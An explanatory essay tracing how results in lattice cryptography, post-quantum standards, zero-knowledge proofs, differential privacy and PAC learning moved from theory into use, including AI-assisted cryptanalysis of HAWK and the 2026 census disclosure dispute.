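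Regev proved that a fast method for solving learning with errors would give a fast quantum algorithm for approximating certain lattice problems in the worst case. Because the proof relies on a quantum computer, it gives no evidence that learning with errors is hard if quantum computers can solve those lattice problems quickly, even if ordinary computers can't. Chris Peikert removed the quantum step in 2009, under more restrictive conditions.

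### Smaller keys, more structure

Plain learning with errors is bulky because every sample needs its own random coefficients. In 2010 Vadim Lyubashevsky, Peikert and Regev published a ring version, in which each row of coefficients determines the next. The numbers move one place to the right, and the last one goes to the front with its sign changed, so the row after 5, 8, 2, 9 is −9, 5, 8, 2. A first row of 256 numbers therefore determines all 256 rows, or 65,536 numbers. When the row length is a power of two, mathematicians call the underlying arithmetic a power-of-two cyclotomic ring.

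ML-KEM, the encryption standard that came out of this work, uses a compromise called the module version. It arranges blocks of 256 numbers in a square, two, three or four to a side. The middle size has a public key of 1,184 bytes, while FrodoKEM, which uses plain learning with errors and aims for the same strength, needs 15,632 bytes.

The ring version also has a worst-case theorem, but the worst case is only over lattices with the same repeating pattern, which might all be easier than lattices in general. An early warning came in 2014, when researchers at GCHQ revealed that they had designed a structured lattice scheme, Soliloquy, and dropped it after finding a quantum attack that used the structure. Their attack did not extend to learning with errors, and most designers accepted the risk because the structure made keys a tenth of the size.

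### From 69 candidates to the browser

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for proposals in 2016 and accepted 69 the following year. NIST's *Workshops and Timeline* (2017) lists six public conferences on them between 2018 and 2025. In 2023 the cryptographer Daniel Bernstein counted nearly half of the 69 proposals as broken, meaning that at least the smallest version of each was weaker than it should have been.

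SIKE was the most dramatic failure. It used maps between elliptic curves and had unusually small keys, and in early July 2022 NIST kept it for a further round of study. By the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru had recovered the private key of its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE's users had to publish the positions of a few extra points so that both sides would arrive at the same key, and the attack used a 1997 theorem by Ernst Kani to recover the private key from those points. The extra points made SIKE's problem easier than the general problem of finding a map between two such curves, which still appears to be hard.

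Many cryptographic failures occur one level above the hardness assumption, in the constructions built on it. In *AI Grinding for Fun and Cryptanalysis* (Olejnik and Naskrecki, 2026), AI agents searched for flaws in published designs, many of them lattice-based, and eight constructions failed, all at this level. One was a voting protocol, where the flaw meant that a voter under threat could no longer hide how they had voted.

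In July 2022 NIST chose four schemes to standardize, three of them based on lattices. It issued two of the lattice schemes as standards in August 2024: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures. Signal had already added an earlier version of ML-KEM to its messaging app in 2023, and Apple's iMessage followed in early 2024. The Hacker News reported that Zoom adopted it for meetings that May. Chrome, Edge and Firefox now use ML-KEM by default.

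Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found that the share of visits using post-quantum encryption rose from under 3 percent at the start of 2024 to over 60 percent in February 2026. By September it was about 70 percent for browsers, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare has two post-quantum charts. Only one counts requests* (2026). Only about 15 percent of the servers behind Cloudflare's network supported it, but that figure counts small and large sites equally. Post-quantum signatures are further behind, and protocols rarely use them yet, according to Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026). Forging a signature requires a quantum computer at the time of the forgery, so recording traffic today does not help the forger.

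Learning with errors therefore has a result date of 2005, a first-system date of 2023 and a wide-use date of 2024, which gives a research lag of 18 years and an adoption lag of one. The total is 19 years, the same as for public-key encryption, but almost all of that time came before the first system. Adoption was quick partly because NIST had already done the committee work, and partly because a few companies control most browsers and can update them overnight. The label is "originated" because nobody was encrypting with noisy equations before Regev.

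### How much the proofs contributed

The history of NTRU suggests that the worst-case theorems don't deserve all the credit for this. Jeffrey Hoffstein, Jill Pipher and Joseph Silverman presented this lattice scheme in 1996, mainly as a faster alternative to RSA, and had no theorem linking it to the worst case. It has needed larger keys over the years but has held up. Damien Stehlé and Ron Steinfeld proved a modified, slower version secure in 2011, so for NTRU the worst-case theory "explained afterwards". OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote computers, made a variant of NTRU its default in April 2022, two years before Chrome turned on ML-KEM's predecessor by default.

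The theorems do not set key sizes either. Designers use a cautious formula to estimate how many operations the best known attack needs, then choose parameters large enough to make it infeasible. For the smallest version of ML-KEM, the estimate was about 2¹¹⁸ operations. In 2022 Neal Koblitz and three colleagues tried to get a figure from the ring version's proof instead. They found the reduction so loose that it gave no meaningful guarantee at practical sizes. Koblitz and Menezes had made the same complaint about older proofs.

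The schemes used in practice also depart from the conditions of the theorem. For 512 unknowns, Regev's proof needs errors with a typical size of about 18, but the errors in the smallest version of ML-KEM lie between −3 and 3. *A Provable Subexponential-Time Algorithm for LWE from n+o(n) Samples* (Hu, 2026) showed that using such small errors can matter in principle. It gave an algorithm for plain learning with errors that works on errors this small and takes about 2 to the power n/ln ln n steps, where n is the number of unknowns. The gain over an ordinary exponential attack is slight, because ln ln n is still below 3 when n is a million. The analysis does not directly apply to ML-KEM, because its coefficients are not independent.

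The theorems provided a way to generate random instances without a hidden weakness, which the knapsack designers had lacked. That seems a real contribution, though a smaller one than the phrase "as hard as the worst case" implies. Regev's definition probably mattered more than his proof, because it gave designers a simple problem to build on and let attackers concentrate on that same problem.

### HAWK

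AI systems began to test these choices in 2026. The security of HAWK, a candidate for a later NIST signature standard, depended on a different lattice problem, in which the public key describes a simple grid after a secret rotation. In July Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack. The model, working with a human researcher, had found an extra symmetry in the lattice. The work took about 60 hours, according to The Hacker News (2026).

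Anthropic estimated that the work needed to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ for HAWK-256, a small version for testing attacks. For the two full-size versions, it fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸², which is still too much to be feasible. CyberScoop describes this as halving the effective key strength, which is somewhat more than those estimates show. Restoring the security margin meant doubling the key size, and small keys had been much of HAWK's appeal. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used GPT-5.6 to attack the scheme by another mathematical route.

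HAWK's designers had known about the attack since June, and they withdrew the scheme about 17 hours after the announcement, the newsletter qtonicquantum reports. Researchers had been able to test HAWK since 2022, and it had passed two rounds of expert review. ML-KEM has had more scrutiny, but SIKE and HAWK show that a few years without a known break are weak evidence of security.

### The lattice results of November 2026

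Anthropic's next results concerned the standards themselves. On 30 November it published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, for structured lattice problems, including some ring and module versions of learning with errors. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a new panel of 21 cryptographers, published its assessment the same day. Several members had seen drafts two weeks earlier.

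According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the algorithm takes n^(O(log n)) steps, where n is the length of a block and the number of blocks stays fixed. This running time is quasi-polynomial, meaning it grows faster than any fixed power of n but far more slowly than an exponential. The algorithm works for power-of-two cyclotomic rings, the kind used in ML-KEM and ML-DSA. FN-DSA, a planned signature standard related to NTRU, also uses these rings, and Ryan thinks its security analysis could be affected too.

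Such a formula is a poor guide to the security of real keys. With n = 256 and every hidden factor set to 1, n to the power log₂ n is 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, which would be alarmingly few operations. But CIRG calculated that even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few for the new algorithm to break the smallest standard versions. Previously known attacks need vastly fewer operations than that and are still infeasible. The hidden factors account for the gap between 2⁶⁴ and CIRG's result, and they grow quickly with the number of blocks. The new algorithm gains its advantage as n grows, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA get stronger by adding blocks while n stays at 256.

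CIRG nevertheless expects improvements soon, and does not know whether they will make real keys easier to attack. *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that Anthropic itself is now somewhat less confident in the long-run security of the mathematics behind the two standards. CIRG also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers, are slightly faster than exponential, and follow from an OpenAI result in complexity theory. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026), a derivation written by ChatGPT under Nigel Smart's direction, finds that one such attack would overtake existing methods only at astronomical sizes.

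The episode made plain lattices look more secure. Anthropic reported no faster quantum attack on them and no faster classical attack on mainstream schemes of either kind, and its three other papers strengthened the theory behind plain lattices. CIRG counts this as meaningful evidence for their security. But how informative a failed search is depends on the effort behind it, which is presumably why CIRG also asked AI companies to publish what they tried and how hard they tried. The result bears out the old worry about structure, that the worst-case theorem for ring lattices can be correct and still give little assurance if the worst case is easier than people thought.

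Nobody responsible for the standards has recommended going back to the older systems. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in the standards and told organisations to adopt them faster. The reason, according to CIRG, is that a quantum computer would need far fewer resources to break the older systems than to run the new attack. CIRG also advised using the largest practical key sizes, making schemes easy to replace, and standardising more designs that rest on different mathematics. NIST has already chosen one, HQC, which relies on error-correcting codes.

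In the meantime, most browsers combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve exchange, so an attacker has to break both to read the traffic. Cloudflare describes this as protection against an unexpected breakthrough that makes every version of ML-KEM insecure. The protection is weaker if the undisclosed discoveries of December 2026 do affect elliptic curves, as Matthew Prince warned. On the day of NIST's statement, Cloudflare (2026) brought forward its own deadline for finishing the move, including signatures, from 2029 to 2027.

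## Two definitions with different speeds: zero-knowledge proofs and differential privacy

Learning with errors and Goldwasser and Micali's account of secure encryption were both useful mainly as definitions. Two other definitions from the same research community reached practice at very different speeds. Zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else, were defined in 1985, but the first widely known product that could handle complicated statements appeared in 2016. Differential privacy, which limits what a published statistic reveals about any one person, was defined in 2006, and the US Census Bureau was using a version of it two years later.

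### Proving without revealing

An ordinary proof usually reveals more than the truth of the theorem. Suppose someone claims that a road network has a round trip that visits every town exactly once. The obvious proof is to show the route, but Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989) point out in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* that the reader then knows the route too. The 1985 version of that paper replaced the written proof with a conversation in which a "verifier" asks a "prover" questions that the prover cannot predict, and accepts a very small chance of being fooled.

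Under their definition of zero knowledge, a proof reveals nothing extra if the verifier, without the prover's help, could efficiently produce imitation conversations that nobody can efficiently tell from real ones. This has to hold even for a verifier who picks questions dishonestly to try to learn more.

All the known examples concerned number theory until 1986, when Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson found one that covers almost everything. Their example uses a graph, a set of points with lines joining some of them. The prover claims to know how to colour the points red, green and blue so that no line joins two points of the same colour. One round goes as follows.

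1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random, so that red might become blue throughout, and puts the new colour of each point in its own locked box.
2. The verifier picks one line.
3. The prover unlocks the two boxes at its ends, and the verifier checks that the colours differ.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one line must fail the check. With m lines, the verifier catches a cheating prover with probability at least 1/m in each round, so the prover goes undetected for k rounds with probability at most (1 − 1/m)ᵏ. For a graph with 100 lines, this limit is 37 percent after 100 rounds and about 1 in 23,000 after 1,000 rounds. Cryptographers often want it below 1 in 2¹²⁸, which takes about 8,800 rounds.

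The verifier learns nothing because each round shows only two different colours chosen at random. The verifier can imitate a round by guessing which line will come up, putting two different colours in the boxes at its ends and anything in the others, and starting again if the guess was wrong. The verifier can't combine what different rounds reveal because the prover reshuffles the colours every time.

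The boxes are encrypted messages, so the result assumes that secure encryption exists. Three-colouring is NP-complete, which means a reduction can turn any statement with a short, checkable proof into a statement about colouring a graph. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson therefore concluded in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* that every such statement has a zero-knowledge proof.

This general method required a great deal of computation. A claim about one run of a common hash function might turn into a graph with a million lines. Reducing a cheating prover's chance of going undetected to 1 in 2¹²⁸ would then take some 89 million rounds, with fresh boxes for every point in each round. As a practical protocol, three-colouring counts as "unused".

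### The early exception

In 1986 Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir found a use for the idea that took little computation, by proving only one kind of statement, that a person knows a particular secret number. With the small modulus from the RSA example, n = 2773, a user might keep the number 100 secret and publish 1681, the remainder when its square is divided by 2773. To log in, the user picks a random number, say 50, and sends its square, 2500. The computer then chooses at random whether the user must send the random number itself, 50, or the random number times the secret, which is 2227 after dividing 5,000 by 2773 and keeping the remainder. If the user sends 2227, the computer squares it and gets 1405, the same remainder as 2500 × 1681.

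An impostor can prepare a good answer to either question but not to both, because anyone who had both answers could divide one by the other to get the secret. An impostor therefore fails each round half the time and has about one chance in a million of passing twenty rounds. The computation is a few multiplications, which a 1980s smart card could manage. Sky, a British satellite broadcaster, was using the method by about 1990 to let its decoders recognise genuine viewing cards.

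Fiat and Shamir also removed the need for the verifier to send questions. Instead, the prover hashes a document together with the opening numbers and uses the digits of the result as the questions. The answers then form a digital signature on the document, since nobody without the secret could have produced them. Claus Schnorr designed a more efficient signature of this kind in 1989, but a patent covered it until 2008. Ed25519, a descendant of Schnorr's signature, became a NIST standard and OpenSSH's default key type in 2023. ML-DSA, the lattice signature standard, also uses Fiat and Shamir's method.

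### Making proofs short

For general statements, progress first came from people who were not trying to build anything. Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way for a verifier to check an enormous sum by exchanging messages with a prover. For example, the values of 1 + x + 2xy for every choice of x and y from 0 and 1 add up to 8, and the prover can convince the verifier of that total without the verifier adding up all the terms.

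The prover sums the formula over y only and sends the result, 4x + 2. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1, 2 and 6, add up to 8. The verifier then picks a random x, say 10, and the prover has to defend the new claim that the formula adds up to 42 when x is 10. A prover who had falsely claimed 9 would have to send a different expression, perhaps 5x + 2, and would now have to defend 52. This new claim is also false unless the verifier happens to pick an x at which the two expressions agree, and two different straight lines agree at one point at most. At the end no variables are left to sum over, and the verifier evaluates the formula once. With thirty variables, the sum has about a billion terms, but the protocol takes only thirty rounds.

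Shamir's 1990 paper "IP = PSPACE" extended this method to prove that a verifier with little time can check, by conversation, exactly the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. These include questions such as who wins certain board games with perfect play, for which no short written proof seems to exist. Debate, a proposal for supervising AI systems, draws on this result. The theorem has no direct application, but many of today's proof systems use the method of checking sums, called sum-check.

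In 1992 Sanjeev Arora and several colleagues proved the PCP theorem, on probabilistically checkable proofs. They showed that a written proof can be put into a longer form in which any error shows up almost everywhere. A verifier can then catch a false proof at least half the time by reading a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is.

Joe Kilian used such proofs in the same year to make the conversation short. The prover hashes the long proof in pairs, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and so on until a single hash remains, and first sends the verifier only that hash. When the verifier asks for one position, the prover sends it with the neighbouring hash at each level. For a proof with 2³⁰ positions, about a billion, that is thirty hashes, or 960 bytes. In 1994 Micali applied Fiat and Shamir's trick, which let the prover send one short message that anyone could check.

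That solved the problem in theory 22 years before Zcash, the first prominent product to use short general proofs, but writing down the long proof was infeasible. In 2012, Srinath Setty and colleagues built an experimental system that they described as an improvement of twenty orders of magnitude over a direct implementation, but it was still slow.

### From Pinocchio to Zcash

In 2013, Rosario Gennaro, Craig Gentry, Bryan Parno and Mariana Raykova made the breakthrough by a different route. They expressed a computation as equations between polynomials and tested the equations with a pairing, a special operation on elliptic curves. Cryptographers had started building schemes with pairings only around 2000. Pinocchio, a system that Parno and others built on this method, produced 288-byte proofs however long the computation was, and a computer could typically check one in about ten milliseconds.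 The designers needed only a simpler relative of the PCP theorem, so the theorem guided this work but was not a component of it.

Zcash, a cryptocurrency launched in October 2016, used a version of Pinocchio. A Bitcoin payment is visible to everyone, because everyone has to check that the payer owns the money and hasn't already spent it. A private Zcash payment comes with a proof of those facts that hides the payer, the recipient and the amount. Making the proof at first took about 40 seconds and 3 gigabytes of memory. A redesign in 2018 cut this to a few seconds and about 40 megabytes.

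The redesign also removed a serious bug. In March 2018 Ariel Gabizon, who worked for the company behind Zcash, found that the published setup procedure released extra numbers that would have let an attacker create unlimited counterfeit money. The paper describing that version had relied on Pinocchio's security proof instead of giving its own, and, as with RSA padding, the existing proof didn't cover the engineering change that created the danger. The company kept the bug secret until it had fixed it, and found no sign that anyone had exploited it.

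### Blockchains and birthdays

The most demanding current use is on Ethereum, a blockchain whose thousands of validators each repeat every transaction to check it. If one powerful computer proves that it has processed a block correctly, the validators can check the proof instead. Separate services already do this for batches of transactions, and Ethereum's developers want to do it for the main chain. *Shipping an L1 zkEVM #2* (Kadianakis, 2025) reports that the time to prove a block fell from 16 minutes to 16 seconds in a year, and the cost fell 45-fold. In an October 2026 trial, sixteen high-end graphics cards, split between two versions of the software, reportedly produced proofs in six to seven seconds (EconoTimes, *Ethereum Sepolia Trial Produces Block Proofs in 6 to 7 Seconds*, 2026). Validators still run the transactions themselves, and the Ethereum Foundation plans to make checking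 proofs optional at first.

Designers gained some of this speed by accepting less certainty about security. Many of these systems are STARKs, which descend from the PCP theorem and use hash functions instead of pairings. To keep proofs small, their designers relied on mathematical conjectures, some of which researchers have since disproved. Kadianakis says that a system advertised as having 100 bits of security might have only 80, which would make forging a proof about a million times easier. The foundation set a deadline of the end of 2026 for reaching 128 bits without relying on such conjectures.

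Age checks are a more ordinary use. A government can sign a digital identity card that includes a date of birth, but showing the card to a website reveals who the visitor is. A zero-knowledge proof can instead show that the visitor holds a validly signed card with a birth date at least 18 years ago. In July 2025, Google published software for this called Longfellow (Stapelberg, 2025, *Opening up 'Zero-Knowledge Proof' technology to promote privacy in age assurance*). It combines sum-check with a hash-based method. It works with signatures that governments already issue, so nobody needs a new card (Frigo, Geoghegan and Shelat, *Longfellow Zero Knowledge Credentials*).

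The European Union has been slower to rely on it. The EU added zero-knowledge proofs to its design for an age-check app in October 2025, but the digital-rights group EDRi objected in *Why the EU age-verification tool does not solve privacy concerns* that they were only recommended. When the Commission declared the app ready in April 2026, the iPhone version still lacked them, Biometric Update reported. In August the Commission made them mandatory, while allowing the credential to be presented without a proof as a fallback, according to its *EU Age Verification Blueprint*. Seven countries are running pilots. The library underlying the EU's separate reference app for digital identity wallets includes Longfellow, but the app does not enable it, according to *Clear Human Web* (2026).

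The fallback matters because a much simpler method provides most of the same privacy. An issuer can give each user a batch of single-use vouchers that show only that the holder is over 18. Websites can't use the vouchers to link a user's visits, but a website and an issuer can identify the user by comparing serial numbers. A zero-knowledge proof prevents this. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026) sets out this trade-off and warns that Google's method is complex, very recent and not yet checked by the wider community. Cryptographers have had another, well-tested type of anonymous credential since about 2000, and few organisations adopted that either. Ordinary institutions seem to want the extra privacy less than cryptographers expected.

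### A limit on what statistics reveal

Statistical agencies have the opposite problem, since they want to publish facts about a population without revealing information about individuals. Leaving out names is not enough. If a town publishes that 130 residents have a certain illness, and then 129 after one person moves away, anyone who noticed the move knows that person's diagnosis. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved more generally that anyone who gets sufficiently accurate answers to enough questions about a database can reconstruct nearly all of it.

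The statistician Tore Dalenius suggested in 1977 that no one should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it, much as a ciphertext should reveal nothing about its message. Cynthia Dwork showed that no useful database can meet this standard. If a study finds that smoking causes cancer, an insurer learns something about every smoker, including those who were not in the study.

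*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2006) instead required that one person's record make little difference to what is published. A randomised method of publishing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for any two databases that differ in one person's record and any set of outputs, the probability of getting an output in that set from one database is at most e^ε times the probability from the other. The number ε (epsilon) measures how much privacy a person can lose, so smaller values give more protection. The definition makes no assumptions about what else an attacker knows.

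To meet it, an agency can add random noise in proportion to the most that one person can change the answer. One person changes a count by at most 1, so with ε = 0.5 the noise should come from a Laplace distribution of scale 1/0.5 = 2. Its density, ¼e^(−|x|/2), peaks at zero and falls equally on both sides. The noise is between −2 and 2 about 63 percent of the time, and between −6 and 6 about 95 percent.

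Suppose the town publishes 133. If the true count is 130, the noise was 3, and if it is 129, the noise was 4. Noise of 3 is more likely than noise of 4, but only by a factor of e^0.5, or about 1.65. Someone who thought there was a 50 percent chance that the missing resident was ill can therefore raise that estimate to at most 62 percent. An error of a few people hardly matters in a count of 10,000, but it can be larger than the count itself when the count is 3.

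Privacy losses add up. Ten such statistics about the same people have a combined ε of 5, and the factor becomes 148, enough in the worst case to raise a probability from 50 percent to over 99 percent. An agency therefore has to set a total privacy budget and divide it among everything it publishes. Theorists have found methods that answer far more questions within a given budget, but some of these, including a well-known 2008 method by Avrim Blum, Katrina Ligett and Aaron Roth, take exponential time and remain unused in that form.

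### From commuting maps to phones

The Census Bureau first used differential privacy in 2008, for OnTheMap, a website that shows where people live and work, according to *An American privacy emergency* (Dwork, 2026). The designers had to weaken the definition slightly because most pairs of places have no commuters between them, and the noise required by the original definition would have filled the map with imaginary commuters.

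Google followed in 2014 with RAPPOR, which collected statistics from the Chrome browser. It builds on a survey technique from 1965. To answer an embarrassing question, you toss a coin. If it lands heads, you tell the truth. If it lands tails, you toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. If 4,000 of 10,000 people say yes, about 2,500 of those answers came from the second toss. The other 1,500 came from the half who told the truth, so the true answer is yes for about 3,000 of the 10,000.

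This has an ε of about 1.1 and doesn't require anyone to trust Google, because the browser adds the noise before sending the data. But the estimate of 3,000 is typically off by nearly 90, while a trusted agency that added Laplace noise to the true total could reach the same ε with a typical error of about one. The method therefore suits companies with many millions of users.

Apple announced in 2016 that it would use differential privacy to learn which new words and emoji people typed on their phones. A year later, Jun Tang and colleagues reverse-engineered Apple's desktop software and found that it allowed an ε of up to 16 and reset this budget every day. Differential privacy limits how much one person's data can change the probability of any output, but an ε of 16 allows a factor of e¹⁶, or almost nine million. The formal guarantee was therefore very weak, although the noise still gave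 some protection in practice. Koblitz and Menezes made a similar complaint about loose reductions, which can prove a scheme secure yet guarantee little at the parameters used in practice.

### The census dispute

The Census Bureau had protected its main tables since 1990 by swapping some households between neighbourhoods. Before the 2020 census, it tested that protection by attacking its own 2010 tables. Staff reconstructed a record for each of 308 million residents, and 46 percent of the records were exactly right. They then matched the records with commercial data and correctly named about 52 million people. Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that random guessing would also produce many correct records, since small neighbourhoods contain few combinations of age and sex.

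After the Bureau switched to differential privacy, users of its figures complained about accuracy. Christopher Kenny and colleagues found in 2021 that the noise in a trial version made it hard to draw voting districts of equal population and distorted counts in racially mixed areas. The Bureau responded by raising ε for its tables of people from 10.3 to 17.14. This improved the figures but weakened the privacy guarantee, since e^17.14 is about 28 million. Defenders replied that the total ε is spread over many tables, so the privacy loss from any one is much smaller.

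On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, banned adding noise to any of the Bureau's statistical products (*Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products*, 2026). The Bureau must instead "coarsen" its figures, for example by rounding them or grouping ages into ranges, and may withhold figures as a last resort. In *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the Bureau explains that noise had led to concerns about accuracy and trust, and concedes that the new methods can reduce detail for small areas and groups.

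Dwork and other researchers argue that the motive was political. They quote an organisation founded by the White House budget director, which complained that differential privacy makes it impossible to find out individuals' citizenship status. Dwork is defending her own invention, but the text of the order gives the argument some support because it also bans swapping. Concerns about the accuracy of differential privacy in particular can hardly explain that.

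She also shows that coarsening can fail to protect anyone. Her example is a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. In a version with invented figures, the county publishes five totals, each covering two firms.

| Published total | Employees |
|---|---|
| Beer-related firms in North Bend | 50 |
| Beer-related firms in South Bend | 40 |
| Both breweries | 65 |
| Both bottling companies | 25 |
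| The two publicly owned firms (North Bend's brewery and South Bend's bottler) | 55 |

Subtracting the bottling total from North Bend's total gives 25, which is how many more employees North Bend's brewery has than South Bend's bottler. Together those two firms have 55 employees, so the brewery has 40 and the bottler 15. Anyone with all five totals can work out every firm's figure, although no single total is enough to work out any of them.

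The order has already been disruptive. In August the Bureau indefinitely delayed new figures from the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of households, according to a protest letter from The Census Project (2026), a coalition of data users. The Bureau plans to show a trial version of its new methods for the 2030 census in mid-2027.

### Training language models

Language models can repeat passages from their training text, including any private ones. In 2016 Martín Abadi and colleagues adapted differential privacy to neural networks. Training makes many small corrections to the network, each based on a batch of examples. Their method caps each example's contribution to a correction, then adds noise to the sum of the contributions.

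In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model trained from the start with differential privacy, with an ε of at most 2. Google tested the model and found no sign that it had memorised its training text, but it performed only about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee also covers a single stretch of about a thousand tokens (words or parts of words), not a person, so a fact that appears in many documents has less protection. The leading companies have not adopted the method for their main models, which could not compete if they were five years behind.

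### Why the speeds differed

Dating the wide use of either definition takes judgement. For differential privacy, 2016 seems fair, because Apple's use of it on phones reached hundreds of millions of people. General zero-knowledge proofs are not yet the default in any major industry, although the EU's August 2026 rule comes close to making them so.

| | Result | First system | Wide use | Research lag | Adoption lag |
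|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-knowledge identification and signatures | 1985 | 1990 | 2023 | 5 years | 33 years |
| General zero-knowledge proofs | 1985 | 2016 | not yet | 31 years | over 10 years |
| Differential privacy | 2006 | 2008 | 2016 | 2 years | 8 years |

Zero-knowledge proofs led to a new practice, while differential privacy guided an existing one. Agencies were already adding noise to their data, and the definition of differential privacy gave them a way to calculate how much they needed.

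Much of the difference in research lag comes from how much computation the first construction needed. Laplace noise takes a line or two of code and runs on any computer. The first general zero-knowledge proofs were correct but needed far too much computation to use, and making them practical took pairings, new ways of encoding computations and a great deal of engineering. Faster hardware helped, but two decades of it supply a factor of perhaps ten thousand, far short of the twenty orders of magnitude that Setty and colleagues described.

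Demand also affected the speed of adoption. American law makes it a crime for the Census Bureau to publish data that identify a person, and the Bureau employed statisticians to prevent that. Nobody had a similar need for zero-knowledge proofs, because a bank that wants to check a claim can ask to see the documents or hire an auditor. Cryptocurrencies created the need, since their users are strangers who must check claims without trusting one another, and they also brought investors who would pay for the research.

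The amount of computation required and the demand for the result could each explain the difference in speed between these two cases, so the comparison alone can't show which mattered. Fiat and Shamir's method helps a little. It came from the same definition as Zcash, but it needed little computation, a broadcaster already had a problem with forged cards, and it was in use within five years. The anonymous credentials of about 2000 were also practical to compute, but no institution urgently needed them, and they were little used for two decades. This suggests that an efficient construction isn't enough for quick adoption unless someone already has the problem it solves.

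Differential privacy also had a shorter lag partly because organisations can adopt it with a weak guarantee. An organisation can set ε to 16 or 17, keep most of its accuracy, and still say that it uses differential privacy. A proof system with such a weak guarantee would let people counterfeit money, and others would notice the failure. There are far fewer known large deployments with the stricter values of ε that theorists usually have in mind, around 1 or less.

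## PAC learning: from a question about weak learners to boosted trees

In 1984 Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, defined what it means to succeed at learning a general rule from examples. A bank might want to use its records of past loans, each marked as repaid or not, to find a rule for judging new applicants. No number of past loans can guarantee that the rule is always right, because the next applicant may be unlike all the earlier ones.

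Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, therefore asked for something weaker. The learner receives random examples from a source it knows nothing about. A class of rules is learnable if some polynomial-time algorithm works for every rule in the class and every possible source. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a rule that is wrong on at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same source. Such a rule is "probably approximately correct", so the model is usually called PAC learning.

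Statisticians had long studied how many examples a learner needs. Valiant added the requirement that the computation be feasible, and proved that three classes of logical formula can be learned this way. He also argued from cryptography that if secure ciphers exist, some easily computed rules can't be learned efficiently. A good cipher is easy to compute with the key, but someone without the key can't imitate it, even after seeing many messages and their ciphertexts.

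### How many examples are enough

Suppose the learner has a finite set H of candidate rules, one of which is correct, and picks any rule that agrees with all m examples. The following argument shows how many examples are enough.

1. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of new examples. A bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and with m independent examples with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm).
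2. H contains at most |H| bad rules, so the probability that any of them agrees with all the examples is at most |H|e^(−εm).
3. This is no more than δ if m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

Logicians call a rule such as "has a job, owns a home and has never missed a payment" a conjunction. If the bank records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, a rule can require, forbid or ignore each one. That makes 3²⁰ possible rules, or about 3.5 billion, and the natural logarithm of this number is 21.97. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × (21.97 + 3.00), so 500 examples are enough. The learner can also find a suitable rule quickly, by starting with all 40 possible conditions and crossing out any that a good borrower fails to meet.

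Because the bound depends on the logarithm of |H|, doubling the number of rules adds only 14 examples to the bound. Restricting the rules still matters. If H contained every possible rule about the 20 facts, the bound would be 14.5 million examples, although only about a million different applicants are possible. The bound also assumes that some rule in H is perfect. Without that assumption, a similar argument shows that about 5,100 examples are enough to estimate every conjunction's error rate to within five percentage points.

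The count |H| doesn't help when there are infinitely many rules, such as all the straight lines that could separate two groups of points. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis had dealt with this problem in Moscow by 1971. Their measure, now called the VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can split three suitably placed points in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in every way, so their VC dimension is 3. In the 1980s, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues showed that the VC dimension could replace ln|H| in Valiant's model, apart from some extra factors.

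Vapnik's work led to what became the support vector machine, which he and two colleagues at Bell Labs introduced in 1992. It separates two groups of data with the line that leaves the widest gap, or margin, between them. The method was a standard way to classify text and images until neural networks displaced it. Vapnik's line of work developed alongside Valiant's and owed little to it.

### Can a poor learner become a good one?

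In 1988 Valiant and his student Michael Kearns asked whether some general method could turn every weak learner, meaning one that is only slightly better than guessing and right perhaps 51 percent of the time, into an accurate one. They had reason to doubt it, because running a learner many times and taking a majority vote does not help if it keeps making the same mistakes. They had also found that, when all inputs are equally likely, there are rules a learner can predict slightly better than chance but not accurately.

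Robert Schapire, a graduate student at MIT, found in 1989 that a weak learner can always be turned into a strong one. *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (Schapire, 1990) gives the full proof, which runs the weak learner three times.

1. The learner sees ordinary examples and produces a rule.
2. It then sees a mixture of examples on which that rule is right exactly half the time. The first rule is useless on this mixture, so the learner has to find something new.
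3. Finally, it sees only examples on which the first two rules disagree.

If each rule has an error rate of a on the examples it was trained on, a majority vote of the three is wrong at most 3a² − 2a³ of the time, so an error rate of 40 percent falls to at most 35.2 percent. Repeating the process with the trio as the new learner lowers this bound to 28.4, 19.7, 10.1 and then 2.8 percent, at which point the vote combines up to 243 weak rules.

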